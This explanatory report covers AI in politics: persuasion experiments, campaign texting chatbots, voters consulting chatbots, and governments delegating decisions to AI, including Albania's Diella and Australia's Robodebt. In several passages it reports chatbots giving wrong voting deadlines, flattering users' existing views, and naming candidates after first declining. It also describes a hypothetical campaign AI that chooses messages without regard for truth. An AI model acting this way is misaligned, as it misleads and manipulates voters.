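Acting on a political opinion takes more effort than stating it in a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, from April 2026, reports two experiments on action with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4, which asked them to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. The control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic instead. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

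The conversations raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised donations, though by less. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation behind the petition an average of 8 pence more from a bonus payment. In the second, the share who sent a donation to that organisation rather than to another charity rose by 6.1 points.

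The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across the 15 versions in the first experiment (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) or the 8 in the second (0.18). With so few versions, they could have missed a moderate correlation. In the first experiment, the true value could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

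The comparison of strategies is firmer evidence. In the second experiment, instructing the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for the petition but the worst for getting signatures, which rose by 16.2 points. Signatures rose by 21.2 points when the chatbot helped people plan when and how they would act, and by 20.6 when it led them from small commitments to larger ones. A chatbot that could mix all the techniques did best, at 23.7. All eight strategies worked, and the gap between the best and the worst was much narrower for signatures than for opinions.

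Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from those who already supported it. An experiment that measured only opinions would miss the effect of a chatbot that got many sympathisers to act without changing anyone's mind.

In the fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude had more than three times the canvassers' effect but did not bring in three times as much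 money, because people in the control group also gave.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation. The money had come from the researchers, and signing a petition took a minute and brought some unwanted email, so neither result shows that a chatbot could get someone to stand in line at a polling station or give a day's wages to a party.

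## How far do these effects reach in real elections?

People who join a persuasion experiment have agreed to talk with a chatbot. A campaign has to find voters willing to do the same, and most are busy with other things. In *Here's what it might look like if A.I. is deployed to sway elections* (2023), the political scientist Archon Fung and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig imagined a machine that could reach every voter. They called it Clogger, and its only objective is to get the candidate who uses it elected.

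Clogger uses a language model to write texts, emails and social media posts for each voter individually. Through reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which a program repeats whatever has worked, its messages become more and more likely to change a vote. It also adapts to each voter's replies and to what it has learned from other voters, so the messages turn into a conversation over the campaign. Fung and Lessig add that Clogger would choose messages without regard for whether they were true and might use methods no human would think of, such as burying a rival's messages under sports news.

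The other party would then need a similar machine, which Fung and Lessig call Dogger, and the party with the better machine would win. They argue that such an election would not be democratic, even though people would still give speeches, vote and count the votes, because the candidates' ideas would have little to do with the result.

Campaigns now have Clogger's individual messages and conversations, but its learning exists mainly in the laboratory, where Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to pick the most persuasive replies. The model learned from participants who rated their own opinions within minutes. A campaign has no such feedback, because the ballot is secret. American public records show whether someone voted but not for whom, and only after the election. Clogger would have to learn from substitutes such as replies or opinion polls, and might become very good at getting replies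 from people who never change their vote.

### Campaign texts in 2026

A growing number of campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used AI to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. A campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and web pages, and the vendor loads them into a chatbot. The chatbot texts voters first, and they can answer, ignore it or opt out.

The vendor Convos.ai says its chatbot discusses only material the campaign supplied. Its system scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign). The Democratic firm Vector Political trains its chatbots in deep canvassing, which means listening at length and then connecting the voter's experiences to the cause. A second bot checks the chatbots' answers for mistakes.

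These chatbots are more restrained than Clogger, and people still decide what to do with the results. For example, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, phoned voters whom the tool had rated as strongly opposed to him. The restraint may make the chatbots less persuasive. In Hackenburg's experiments, listening at length before arguing worked less well than simply trying to persuade, and a chatbot limited to press releases has fewer facts to offer.

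Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that the firm had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2 per cent. Parsi's campaign sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per cent. Santalucia also said that 10 to 20 per cent of the people who reply stay for at least an hour. Vector sells the service and so has an interest in reporting impressive figures, but the reply rate it gave is low. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work in Republican politics and at Facebook, says campaigns are "still very much in the experimental stage".

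### From texts to votes

At Vector's rate, a million texts would lead to about 11,700 conversations (1,000,000 × 35,000 ÷ 3,000,000). In the US experiment around the 2024 presidential election, about 1 in 25 people went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them, according to The Spokesman-Review. If the same share of people in these conversations did so, the candidate would gain about 470 supporters, or one for every 2,100 texts. The candidate's margin would grow by about 940 votes if they had all supported the main rival before, and by about 470 if they had all been undecided.

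The rate was higher in Canada and Poland, at roughly 1 in 10. Futurism gives the American rate as 1 in 21 for the chatbot that supported Harris and 1 in 35 for the one that supported Trump. The table applies each rate to a million texts. Its last column assumes that a third of those persuaded stay persuaded for a month, because about a third of the average change in opinion lasted that long in the experiments.

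| Borrowed rate | People who change their intention | Still changed after a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 35 (Trump chatbot, US) | 330 | 110 |
| 1 in 25 (both chatbots, US) | 470 | 160 |
| 1 in 21 (Harris chatbot, US) | 560 | 190 |
| 1 in 10 (Canada and Poland) | 1,170 | 390 |

The borrowed rate may be too high. The researchers recruited people to have a whole conversation, whereas someone who answers a text can stop after one message. People who answer a candidate's text may already support that candidate, in which case the chatbot cannot win them over. The rate also seems to count everyone who crossed over, while a persuasion effect would subtract those who would have done so anyway.

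The estimate could also be too low. Few voters know much about a candidate for the state legislature, so their opinions may be easier to change than opinions of Trump or Harris. Some of Vector's conversations last over an hour, compared with a median of about six minutes in the experiment. A campaign can send its texts the weekend before the vote, so the effect has little time to fade, and have volunteers phone people afterwards. The calculation also leaves out supporters the chatbot persuades to vote. In the petition experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause.

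The low reply rate limits the number of voters won more than the chatbot's persuasiveness does. Doubling the share of people who reply would win as many voters as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness, and a reply rate of 1.2 per cent has a lot of room to grow. But replies could also become rarer once every campaign sends such texts and the novelty wears off. At the US rate, all 35,000 of Vector's conversations would have changed about 1,400 people's intentions, spread over every race the firm worked on. Parsi's 400 conversations would have changed about 16.

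### Voters who ask a chatbot themselves

Far more people used chatbots without a campaign prompting them. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October for *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), and 8 per cent said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections. That is roughly 21 million of the approximately 265 million adults in the United States, or about 600 times the number of Vector's conversations. The share was 11 per cent among adults under 50 and 4 per cent among older people.

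Other surveys found higher figures. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May poll in which 15 per cent of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. In a September survey for a political consultants' foundation, about one in five voters said they consulted chatbots about election news and voting, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). The questions and the groups surveyed differ, and some people may count the AI summary above their search results as chatbot use while others do not.

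Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, told NPR that he spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT. He usually votes Republican but avoids candidates from Trump's movement. ChatGPT said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson thinks it is "kind of a people pleaser" that speaks well of whatever the user already prefers.

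Of the people in Pew's survey who used chatbots for the election, 76 per cent asked where candidates stood and 71 per cent wanted to check something they had heard. But 40 per cent, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions for how to vote.

Researchers at Yale University observed such conversations in October. About 2,500 people in 35 states with Senate races took part, all of whom used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 36 per cent asked for help choosing a candidate. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, the answers depended on how much a person had revealed. When people asked for a recommendation without giving their views, only Grok named a candidate with any regularity, in 14 per cent of conversations. After people had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent, with Grok and Gemini in between.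 The researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or changed anyone's vote.

Princeton University researchers got a very different result for ChatGPT in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and sent questions through the users' accounts in the last four days of the campaign. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Each request gave one priority, such as the cost of living, and immediately asked for a name, while the Yale participants could hold a conversation with the chatbot.

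A reporter's test points to the same explanation. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, all five chatbots tested declined at first to say whom to vote for in New York. After two or three prompts, including a claim to be in a hurry, all except Gemini listed candidates to match the made-up voter's politics. So a chatbot may pass a one-question test and still advise many of the people who keep talking to it.

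The Princeton team repeated its test about a week after the election with 167 users, who asked ChatGPT whom they should have voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. Before the vote, 78 per cent of its answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, a non-profit that collects official voting information, but afterwards none did. OpenAI may have relaxed a safeguard, or ChatGPT may have handled a question about a past election differently.

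Anthropic's own figures make requests for advice look rare. In its sample of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from late September, 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting and 0.01 per cent asked how to vote, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results* (2026). That is about 25 of roughly 1,275 election conversations, or 2 per cent, far below the 36 per cent in the Yale study. But the Yale figure counts people, who may ask for advice in only one of several conversations, and it comes from closer to the election. On Election Day, over 5 per cent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

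### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can also keep someone from voting, without persuading them of anything, by giving the wrong deadline. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI summaries. NPR reports that in October, 13.9 per cent of the systems' answers to questions about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The errors in 5.9 per cent of the answers could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

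Claude did worst on these questions. One in three of its answers contained wrong or outdated information, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that the researchers did part of their testing through an API, which lets programmers query a model directly, and that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The researchers replied that they had compared the API with the app in a separate internal study and found similar results. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic planned to start giving users of its app official voting information later in October, and a test through the API could miss that change. To judge the reply, outsiders would need to see the internal comparison and know whether it came before or after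 the change.

Pew's figures imply that about 3 per cent of adults, or some 8 million people, asked chatbots about registration, polling places or postal voting. If each received one answer and 5.9 per cent of the answers could mislead, about 500,000 people would have received a misleading one. This is probably too high, because the 5.9 per cent covers all seven systems, and ChatGPT, the chatbot Americans use most, did better than Claude and Copilot. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT use at 44 per cent of adults. Many people would also have checked the answer, or had already registered. There is no obvious reason why such errors would favour one party, so they could keep many people from voting without changing the result.

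Chatbots seem to have done worse in elections outside the United States. Anchor Change, a newsletter about technology and politics, describes a test by the British think tank Demos in which AI services answered 34 per cent of questions about three Scottish constituencies with misinformation. The services invented scandals, gave wrong election dates and said that voters needed identification when they did not. The newsletter guesses that technology companies gave Scotland low priority.

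### Covert operations

An operation closer to Clogger would hide who was behind it. Little public information is available about such operations in the 2026 campaign. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* reports that Anthropic acted against foreign-operated networks that tried to use AI for fabricated news, but it does not give the number of people who saw any of it. Anthropic found that about 0.002 per cent of the conversations it sampled, or roughly five, broke its rules on elections.

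Five conversations can still matter, because one operator could use a single conversation to produce material for thousands of readers. A company also sees only what happens on its own service. Someone who runs a freely available model on a private computer leaves no record for a company to check, and even a small model can be persuasive with extra training. Anthropic's count is therefore a poor measure of how much covert persuasion took place.

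### Why the effect on results may be small

In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns sometimes moved people months before the vote, but the effect faded by election day. Kalla and other researchers later found chatbots more persuasive than advertisements. The two findings are compatible because a chatbot can do better than an advertisement among people who pay attention and still change few votes in a real campaign.

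Getting voters' attention is the bigger obstacle for texting, since nearly 99 per cent of Vector's messages led to no conversation. Voters who seek out a chatbot pay attention, but they choose the questions, and many want facts rather than an argument for one side. In a University of Toronto news article, Macdonald (2026) describes a chatbot that tells voters where the parties stand. The researchers found that it could educate people but had little effect on which party they preferred or how they meant to vote.

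The small slant the Princeton team found would mostly confirm opinions that voters already held. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of a user, its answers moved towards that user's party by about a tenth of a standard deviation. On a seven-point scale, answers with memory were at least a point closer to the user's party 19 per cent of the time and at least a point further away 14 per cent of the time. A Democrat who hears slightly more of the Democratic case will probably vote as before, though perhaps with more confidence.

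Rival campaigns can also cancel each other out. If one side's texts win over 470 people and the other side's win over 400, 870 people have changed their minds but the first candidate has gained a net 70 supporters. A campaign that is alone in using a new tool can do better until its opponents buy the same one. Fung and Lessig would still object, because a small difference between the machines could decide the election. Competition between campaigns also does little to offset the influence of chatbots that voters consult themselves, since the opposing campaign can't take part in those conversations.

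### Close races and obscure contests

Small effects can decide very close elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and a congressional race in Iowa was decided by six votes in 2020. By the earlier arithmetic, Parsi's 400 conversations would have been enough to change a result like Iowa's. However, a traffic jam or a leaflet would also have been enough, and a campaign can't know in advance which race will be that close.

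The Democrats won control of Congress so clearly in 2026 that the slow counts in some states affected only the size of their victory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Election shocker* (2026). Reversing that result would have taken an effect many times larger than Vector's texts could plausibly have had.

The best argument for a larger influence rests on contests that get little news coverage. Anthropic found that Claude's users sought help with comparing the choices or settling on one far more often for judicial races and ballot measures than for better-known contests. One voter in Nashville told NPR that he used chatbots for local candidates but not for the House or Senate. Opinions on these lesser-known contests also seem easiest to change, if the large effect in the experiment on psychedelic drugs is a guide.

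Suppose 100,000 people vote in a judicial election and, as in Pew's survey, 8 per cent consult a chatbot about the election and 40 per cent of those want a suggestion. If one in ten of those 3,200 people follows a suggestion to vote for someone they would not otherwise have chosen, 320 votes change. If the chatbot suggests the same candidate to everyone, that candidate gains all 320. If it tailors its advice to each person's values and the suggestions split 60 to 40 between two candidates, the one suggested more often gains a net 64. Mistakes by advisers with different opinions partly cancel out, but thousands of people who ask the same chatbot may all get the same mistake.

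Candidates can try to influence that advice. NPR reports that campaigns now write web pages specifically so that chatbots will find and repeat them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research which found that AI services kept citing the website of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. A chatbot asked about a Senate race can also draw on years of reporting, but when asked about a race for county judge it may find little except the candidates' own websites.

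Better information can change votes for good reasons too. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a 2024 experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, some of whom used an AI voter guide built on non-partisan data. Those who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and chose candidates who better matched their own policy preferences. If an ordinary chatbot had the same effect in a judicial race, it might affect the result and leave voters better represented.

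Within a month of the vote, Anthropic and the Princeton researchers published analyses of what people asked chatbots and what the chatbots answered, but neither measured whether the answers changed anyone's vote. The most obvious way to measure the effect of campaign texts is to text a random half of a list and later ask everyone how they voted, but this would be hard to do. If a million texts change 470 people's votes, the effect is 0.047 percentage points, and by the usual statistical standards the experiment would need about 18 million people in each half.

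A campaign could learn much more by waiting until a voter replies, then randomly assigning the voter to a chatbot that argues for the candidate or one that only explains where to vote. About 2,500 people in each group would be enough to detect an effect of 4 points, and Vector had 35,000 conversations.

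## Which government decisions have been given to AI so far?

Governments have used AI mostly for advice and drafting, the two lowest levels of delegation. Albania calls its AI system Diella a "virtual minister", but the work its government has documented is that of a chatbot that answers citizens' questions and issues certificates. In August 2026, Diella's role in awarding public contracts was still a plan.

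### How a chatbot joined a cabinet

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced his new government on 11 September 2025 and put Diella, an AI-generated "minister", in charge of public procurement, through which the state buys goods and building work. Its main task would be to assess each bid independently and objectively, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption" and described Diella as a member of the cabinet, Naharnet reported in *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. The government hopes Albania will join the European Union by 2030, and corruption is one of the main obstacles.

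The legal documents were more modest. President Bajram Begaj signed a decree appointing Rama on 12 September and another appointing the other ministers on 15 September. Both made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026). Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that the opposition immediately called this unconstitutional.

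Diella first addressed parliament later that month, appearing on a screen as an animated woman in traditional costume. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave the avatar his own speaking time because the decree had made the system part of his responsibilities. Opposition members banged their fists on their desks, and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes.

### What Diella does

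In late 2023, Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) added a virtual assistant, later named Diella, to e-Albania, the government online portal it runs. Enio Kaso, the agency's director of AI, told WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) that since April 2025 people have been able to request documents such as marriage certificates from Diella and receive them with a digital seal within seconds. By September 2025 the government had counted 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents with Diella's stamp, according to JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

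If no official looks at these requests, the certificates are on the top rung of the ladder, where a system decides alone. But the decision is trivial, because the system only has to check whether the marriage is in the register. The rung shows how much of a decision officials have handed over, not how important the decision is.

Awarding a contract takes judgement, and the government has described Diella's part in it in different ways. The original announcement said the system would assess bids independently, which suggests it would decide alone. Kaso described an advisory role to WBUR, in which AI would help draft the terms of a tender, set the conditions for bidders and estimate the maximum price, while the person who accepts its suggestions remains responsible.

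Rama gave the third version at a press conference on procurement, and the Media and Information Agency published the transcript as *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*. He said that Diella would collect bidders' documents from more than 40 public registers, write the technical specifications, calculate the maximum price, and review and evaluate the offers. Anyone who objected, he said, could have the whole process reviewed by hand. This arrangement is closest to a default decision with a human veto, except that the human review starts only when somebody complains.

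None of this had happened yet. Experts had written 450 pages of specifications, the World Bank had raised no objection to them, and Rama said the government was now ready to start building. Charter 97 (2026) reports that analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella in December 2025 with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to accept because the system did not exist, although an earlier tool may have helped in some smaller way.

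As evidence of progress, Rama noted that 23.5 per cent of contracts in Albania had only one bidder, compared with an average of 32.3 per cent in the European Union. But he gave much of the credit for recent savings to a central purchasing body staffed by people, which has taken over tenders from the ministries.

### The investigation of the agency

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest, accusing them of helping a criminal group control the agency's tenders. The prosecutors said in a statement, reported by Tirana Times, that suspects had used threats and violence to make competing companies withdraw their appeals. They also allege that businessmen took part in tenders as sham competitors.

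By August 2026 the prosecutors had obtained orders to seize more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The prosecutors had not yet indicted anyone, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

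The journalist Katerina Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The allegations don't establish that, because officials may have rigged tenders at the same agency that built a useful chatbot without using the chatbot to hide the rigging.

They do show how little an impartial evaluator could achieve by itself. Suppose three firms bid for a contract, but two are shams that have agreed to lose. A perfect system would rank the three bids correctly and give the contract to the firm that arranged the tender. The award would look competitive in the statistics because it had three bidders. And if a genuine competitor lost because of a ranking error but was frightened into dropping its complaint, the manual review that Rama promised would not take place.

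The people who run the agency could also influence the awards by choosing the software, data and criteria. At the same press conference, Rama said that a new company, wholly owned by the state, would recruit technology specialists and work alongside AKSHI. This change may reduce the risk, but the state would still rely on the honesty of a small technical staff.

### The Constitutional Court's decision

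Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella in both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor the law. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

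The court considered three of its powers and found that none covered the case. It can review general rules, but these passages concerned one person, the prime minister. It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the 39 members had not lost any power of their own. It can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but it found that Diella held no such office, whatever the decrees called it. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reprints the announcement.

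In its published reasons, the court described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It added that Diella isn't a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own, according to a passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The court called Diella an instrument for processing data in public tenders, although according to Rama the system for doing this had not yet been built.

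The court found that in law there had been no appointment to review, so its ruling did not approve the appointment, as the Bosnian broadcaster ATV pointed out. Because the title "minister" gives Diella no power, the court could not give the opposition a ruling on whether the president was allowed to use it.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that the court should have decided the main question, and that a minister clearly has to be a human being who takes political and legal responsibility for decisions. They did not accept that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image, since it conflicts with the laws on how the government is organised. The majority's answer is tidier, because a title without powers leaves nothing to annul. But the dissenters have a point, because a civil servant who gets a recommendation from "the minister" may hesitate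 to question it, even if a court has said the minister is a piece of software.

Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority had said too much. According to Radio Nacional's (2026) summary of the opinion, this judge would have stopped once the court found that the passages were not general rules. Ruling on grounds the applicants had not raised might make it harder for someone else to bring those arguments later, because courts generally refuse to decide the same matter twice.

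In the most far-reaching part of the decision, which concerns AI in general, the court said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Those powers come from the constitution and the law, and the body that holds them stays responsible for whatever it does with AI. The court also said that public bodies using AI need a clear legal basis, human oversight, data protection and safeguards against discrimination and cyberattacks. They must also be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

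If Diella ever evaluates bids, a public body will therefore still formally make the award and answer for it in court. How much control its officials have in practice will depend on whether they have time to study the bids before they sign.

### AI that drafts laws and regulations

In 2023, the city of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed the first law written entirely by AI, according to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously before he revealed that ChatGPT had drafted it.

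Rosário chose the problem and the remedy, but ChatGPT added provisions he had not asked for. The city would have to replace a stolen meter within 30 days, and if it didn't, the resident would not have to pay for water. The councillors could have removed these provisions, but they voted for them without knowing that ChatGPT had added them. The stakes were low, and a human assistant might have added something similar, but the case shows how a drafter can shape policy that elected officials believe is their own.

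The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to link the country's laws with court rulings and data on public services so that AI can track the laws' effects and regularly suggest changes. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Two months later, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026.

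Both plans leave formal authority with the ministers. The 70 per cent figure was a forecast, and outsiders can't check it without knowing which laws AI helped to write and how long similar laws used to take. The Emirates have no elected parliament with the power to reject a law, so a weak draft would face fewer critics there than in Porto Alegre before it took effect.

In the United States, federal agencies have used AI to review regulations. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* described slides from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office created by President Trump, about an AI tool for finding rules that the law does not require. According to the slides, the target was to remove half of roughly 200,000 federal regulations by January 2026, and the housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee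 there told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places.

The speed matters as much as the errors. If ten lawyers had spent two working weeks on nothing else, they would have had about 44 minutes for each section. That is enough time to read a recommendation and perhaps look up a statute, but hardly enough to find out who relies on the rule. The White House said at the time that it had not approved any single plan. Reuters reported that by November 2025 the office no longer existed as a central body.

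The transportation department went from using AI to review rules to using it to draft them. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini, and that officials had heard in a presentation that the model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's top lawyer told staff that rules did not have to be perfect or even very good, only "good enough". One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

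American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, and courts can overturn a rule if the agency hasn't given adequate reasons for it. These steps could catch a bad draft. They work less well if the agency also uses AI to sort and answer the comments, because the same kind of mistake could then pass through every stage.

Most other uses are less dramatic. Schneier and Sanders mention a French government model that helps with parliamentary amendments, and a finding that 20 per cent of staff in American state legislatures used AI by the end of 2024. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) notes that Albania also uses AI to translate its laws and align them with EU law. That work attracted much less attention than Diella but may have more effect on the content of Albanian law.

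### Leaders and judges who ask a chatbot

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. His spokesman said Kristersson did not share sensitive information with the chatbots.

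This was advice, and Kristersson himself disclosed that he sought it. Nothing he said shows that an answer changed a decision. The questions Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT as Britain's technology secretary are on record, because *New Scientist* obtained his chat history through a freedom of information request. He asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The first question concerns policy, but the record can't show whether he believed the answer or checked it with his officials.

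In March 2023, Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, held a launch event for an AI adviser called ION, which had a mirror-like body. It was supposed to analyze what citizens wrote online and summarize their wishes for the government. Ciucă left office three months later. Kristersson's use of chatbots is better evidence of AI advice reaching a head of government.

Judges have been more open about using AI, partly because they have to give reasons. A Colombian judge publicly used AI to help with a ruling in 2023. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in the United States, began consulting chatbots about the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. Schneier and Sanders point out that a judge may have no duty to disclose such help. The same is true of ministers, so the known cases in both groups are probably a small part of the total.

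### Candidates who promised to obey an AI

A few campaigns have asked voters to put an AI in office. In each case the law either kept the AI off the ballot or required a human to run in its place.

| Candidate | Election | Who would have held the office | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | New Zealand general election, planned for 2020 | Nobody, as a chatbot could not legally stand | Never appeared on the ballot |
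| Michihito Matsuda | Mayor of Tama, in Tokyo, 2018 | Matsuda, a human candidate who promised government by AI | Came third with about 4,000 votes |
| AI Steve | British general election, 2024 | Steve Endacott, a businessman | Came last in his constituency with 179 votes |
| VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | Victor Miller, a library worker | Lost in the primary with 327 votes |

The human stand-ins promised to give AI different roles. Endacott's chatbot would have talked with residents and drafted policies from their ideas. Local volunteers would have voted on these policies, and Endacott would have followed the result in parliament. Miller said that VIC would make the decisions and he would carry them out, which is as close as the law allowed to an AI deciding alone.

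Nothing would have forced either man to keep his promise. VIC also depended on OpenAI, whose technology Miller had used to build it. OpenAI shut down the first version during the campaign because its rules did not allow such political use. If Miller had won, the company could presumably have shut down VIC while he was mayor.

These candidates received few votes, but that is weak evidence of how people would respond to a capable system backed by a serious party. Most of the candidacies looked like publicity stunts, and voters treated them that way. In Japan, the software engineer Takahiro Anno had more success with a more modest promise. His party, Team Mirai, uses AI to collect and discuss voters' views, and he won a seat in the upper house in 2025, running as himself rather than as a stand-in for an AI.

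### Automated decisions about benefits

Welfare and health offices were automating decisions long before chatbots, and the shift in effective authority is easier to document there. An American programme that began in six states in January 2026 pays companies to screen certain treatments under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The companies use AI and earn more when they prevent spending they judge wasteful. A human clinician must review every refusal. That puts refusals on the third rung, as defaults that a person can veto, but the clinician works for a company that profits from refusing.

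In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, *Xenophobic Machines*, the model used foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials received no explanation of why it had flagged someone, so they began each case without knowing what to look for. Although the scores were formally only advice on whom to check, in practice they determined which families came under suspicion.

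Some of what followed resulted from a rule that people made and enforced, not from the model. Officials demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes in their paperwork, and for years the courts allowed it. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's welfare agency began in 2016 to compare the income people had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. Where the two did not match, the system, which used no machine learning, divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

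In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The system averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. It bills her for A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

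Before 2016, trained officials had treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for the actual payslips. Under Robodebt, the calculated debt stood unless the person disproved it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. People often no longer had the evidence. The agency went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Australian law allowed the agency to let computer programs make decisions, but this did not make the debts lawful, because dividing someone's annual income by 26 doesn't prove what they earned in a particular fortnight. The government conceded this in court in November 2019. The next year it promised to refund A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that government lawyers had doubted its legality before it began. The scheme went ahead despite their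 warning and determined what hundreds of thousands of people owed for more than three years.

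## Why might delegation to AI be hard to reverse?

Australian officials had been doing Robodebt's checks by hand only a few years before the government abandoned the scheme. A government that has relied on an AI system for a decade might find it much harder to return decisions to people, because it may no longer employ anyone who can do the work, and voters may have lost the leverage to make it try.

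### Why governments need their people

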